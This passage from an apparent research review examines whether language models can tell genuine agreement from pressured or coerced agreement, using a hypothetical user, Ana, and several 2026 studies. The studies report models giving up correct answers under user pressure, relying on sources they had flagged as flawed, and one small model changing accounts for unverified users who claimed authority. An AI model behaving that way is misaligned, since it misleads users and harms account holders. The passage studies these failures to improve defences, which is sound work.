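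In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) found the same gap between noticing and acting when models combined several sources. Six models read a workplace chat in which four people gave conflicting estimates of a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One person sometimes supported their estimate with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error dozens of times too small for a survey of 2,400 people.

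When the models reviewed that claim by itself, they identified the specific flaw at least 95 percent of the time. In the chat, they rarely questioned it, and they often relied on the source even when they did. Impossible statistics added about 74 percent as much influence as valid ones. How often the models spotted the flaw also varied by subject, and almost none of them recognised an impossible figure about marketing, even when they reviewed it by itself.

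Pradhan and Goley also examined the internal activity of two of the models. When a claim appeared alone, they could tell from this activity whether its statistics were valid. In the chat, their accuracy fell to roughly chance. Researchers looking for a "preference" or "pressure" variable inside a network may have the same problem, finding one that they can read in a simple test but that disappears in the situation where the model has to use it.

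### Suspicion and discrimination

An assistant that rejected every "yes" from Ana would never fall for a coerced one, but it wouldn't be any better at recognising coercion. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separate these two qualities with a method from signal detection theory. They challenge a model's answers both when the user is right and when the user is wrong. If H is the share of correct challenges that the model accepts and F the share of incorrect ones, then

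discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

reluctance = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Suppose one model accepts 90 percent of correct challenges and 60 percent of incorrect ones, while another accepts 40 percent and 10 percent. The second model looks much harder to manipulate, but both have a discrimination score of 1.03. They differ only in reluctance, at −0.77 and +0.77.

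Basta and colleagues tested seven models from four companies, and only the two from the GPT-6 family were good at telling correction from manipulation. When a user cited a source the model couldn't check, five models became more likely to give in, and four became worse at telling the two apart. Stronger wording made little difference.

The researchers also had the models act as customer-support agents who could change an account only for verified users. Five of the seven never broke this rule, including some that readily abandoned correct answers. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, broke it mainly when users claimed authority. A model can therefore keep to a firm rule about actions even if its beliefs are easy to sway, which supports protections such as a cap on transfers to relatives.

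Telling models to be careful was less effective. Basta and colleagues instructed models to change an answer only if a recheck or verifiable evidence supported the change. This mostly changed how readily they gave in, and improved discrimination in only one model. Pradhan and Goley gave their models a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for. Every model that the checklist made less reliant on the impossible statistics also relied less on valid ones, although Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on the impossible ones fell about twice as much. An instruction to watch for coercion could similarly lead Ana's assistant to ignore a "stop" that she gives freely.

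He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, had more success by changing how a model processes the text. They had the model quote the words that merely press for an answer and the words that provide relevant information, then reduced its attention to the first and increased its attention to the second. They tested this method on questions where a user insisted on one answer and a supplied passage supported another. The models had to follow the passage, whether or not it was true.

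Without the method, Qwen3.5-9B followed the user 22.5 percent of the time and the passage 44.0 percent. With it, the model followed the user 5.5 percent of the time and the passage 58.2 percent. The benefit largely disappeared when the researchers applied the same changes to randomly chosen words, so it helped that the model itself identified the pressure. But pressure is easier to identify when it appears in the text, and Ana's message may say only "yes" without mentioning the threat.

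Researchers have given less attention to threats themselves. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that coercion had smaller and less consistent effects than deception when one AI agent tried to influence another.

### The distance from Ana's case

In most of these experiments, the listener judges something other than what the speaker wants, and in several the listener is the one under pressure.

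| Study | What the listener had to judge | Where the pressure or bias came from |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Harris | The writer's attitude | An instruction to the writer |
| Kassin and Sukel | The defendant's guilt | The interrogation |
| Chen and colleagues | What two people wanted, or how close they were | The awkwardness of an action |
| Wu and colleagues | The quality of a product | A payment to the speaker |
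| Robinson and colleagues | Which action to take | An adviser's hidden aim |
| Pradhan and Goley | A number | A source's impossible statistics |
| Basta and colleagues | Whether to change an answer or an account | A user pressing the model |
| He and colleagues | Which answer to give | A user pressing the model |
| Smith and colleagues | Whether to accept another agent's proposal | An agent influencing the model |

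The 1967 experiment with people is the closest match, since its readers had to infer an attitude from an assigned statement. But an exam question puts much less pressure on a writer than a threat does, and an opinion about Castro is not quite a preference about one's own life. Among the studies of language models, Wu and colleagues come closest because they consider why a speaker would say something untrue. But their listener wants to know whether a product is good, so the speaker's interests matter only as a source of distortion, whereas Ana's assistant needs to find out what those interests are.

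Resisting pressure and discounting someone else's coerced statement are also different skills. A model might refuse to agree with a user who insists that Paris is in Italy and still take Ana's frightened "yes" at face value, because in her case nobody is pressing the model to do anything it recognises as wrong. Conversely, a model that gives in easily to threats might reason well about threats against other people.

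A direct test could again use people who agreed to something under threat and took it back once they were safe. The language model would estimate how often willing and unwilling people agree under each threat, and then how likely a particular speaker is to want what she agreed to. Suppose it estimates that 95 percent of unwilling people would give in to the relative's threat, and that 30 percent of people in Ana's position want the transfer. Her "yes" can then raise the probability that she wants it to 0.31 at most, so an answer of 0.60 would be inconsistent with the model's own estimates. If it answers 0.31 but only half of unwilling people actually give in, its inference is correct but its estimate of the threat's effect is wrong.

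The same test should include the false story about the bank and the months of grooming. A model that had learned only to distrust a "yes" whenever someone had influenced the speaker would do well on the threats but would wrongly report that the groomed Ana doesn't want the transfer.
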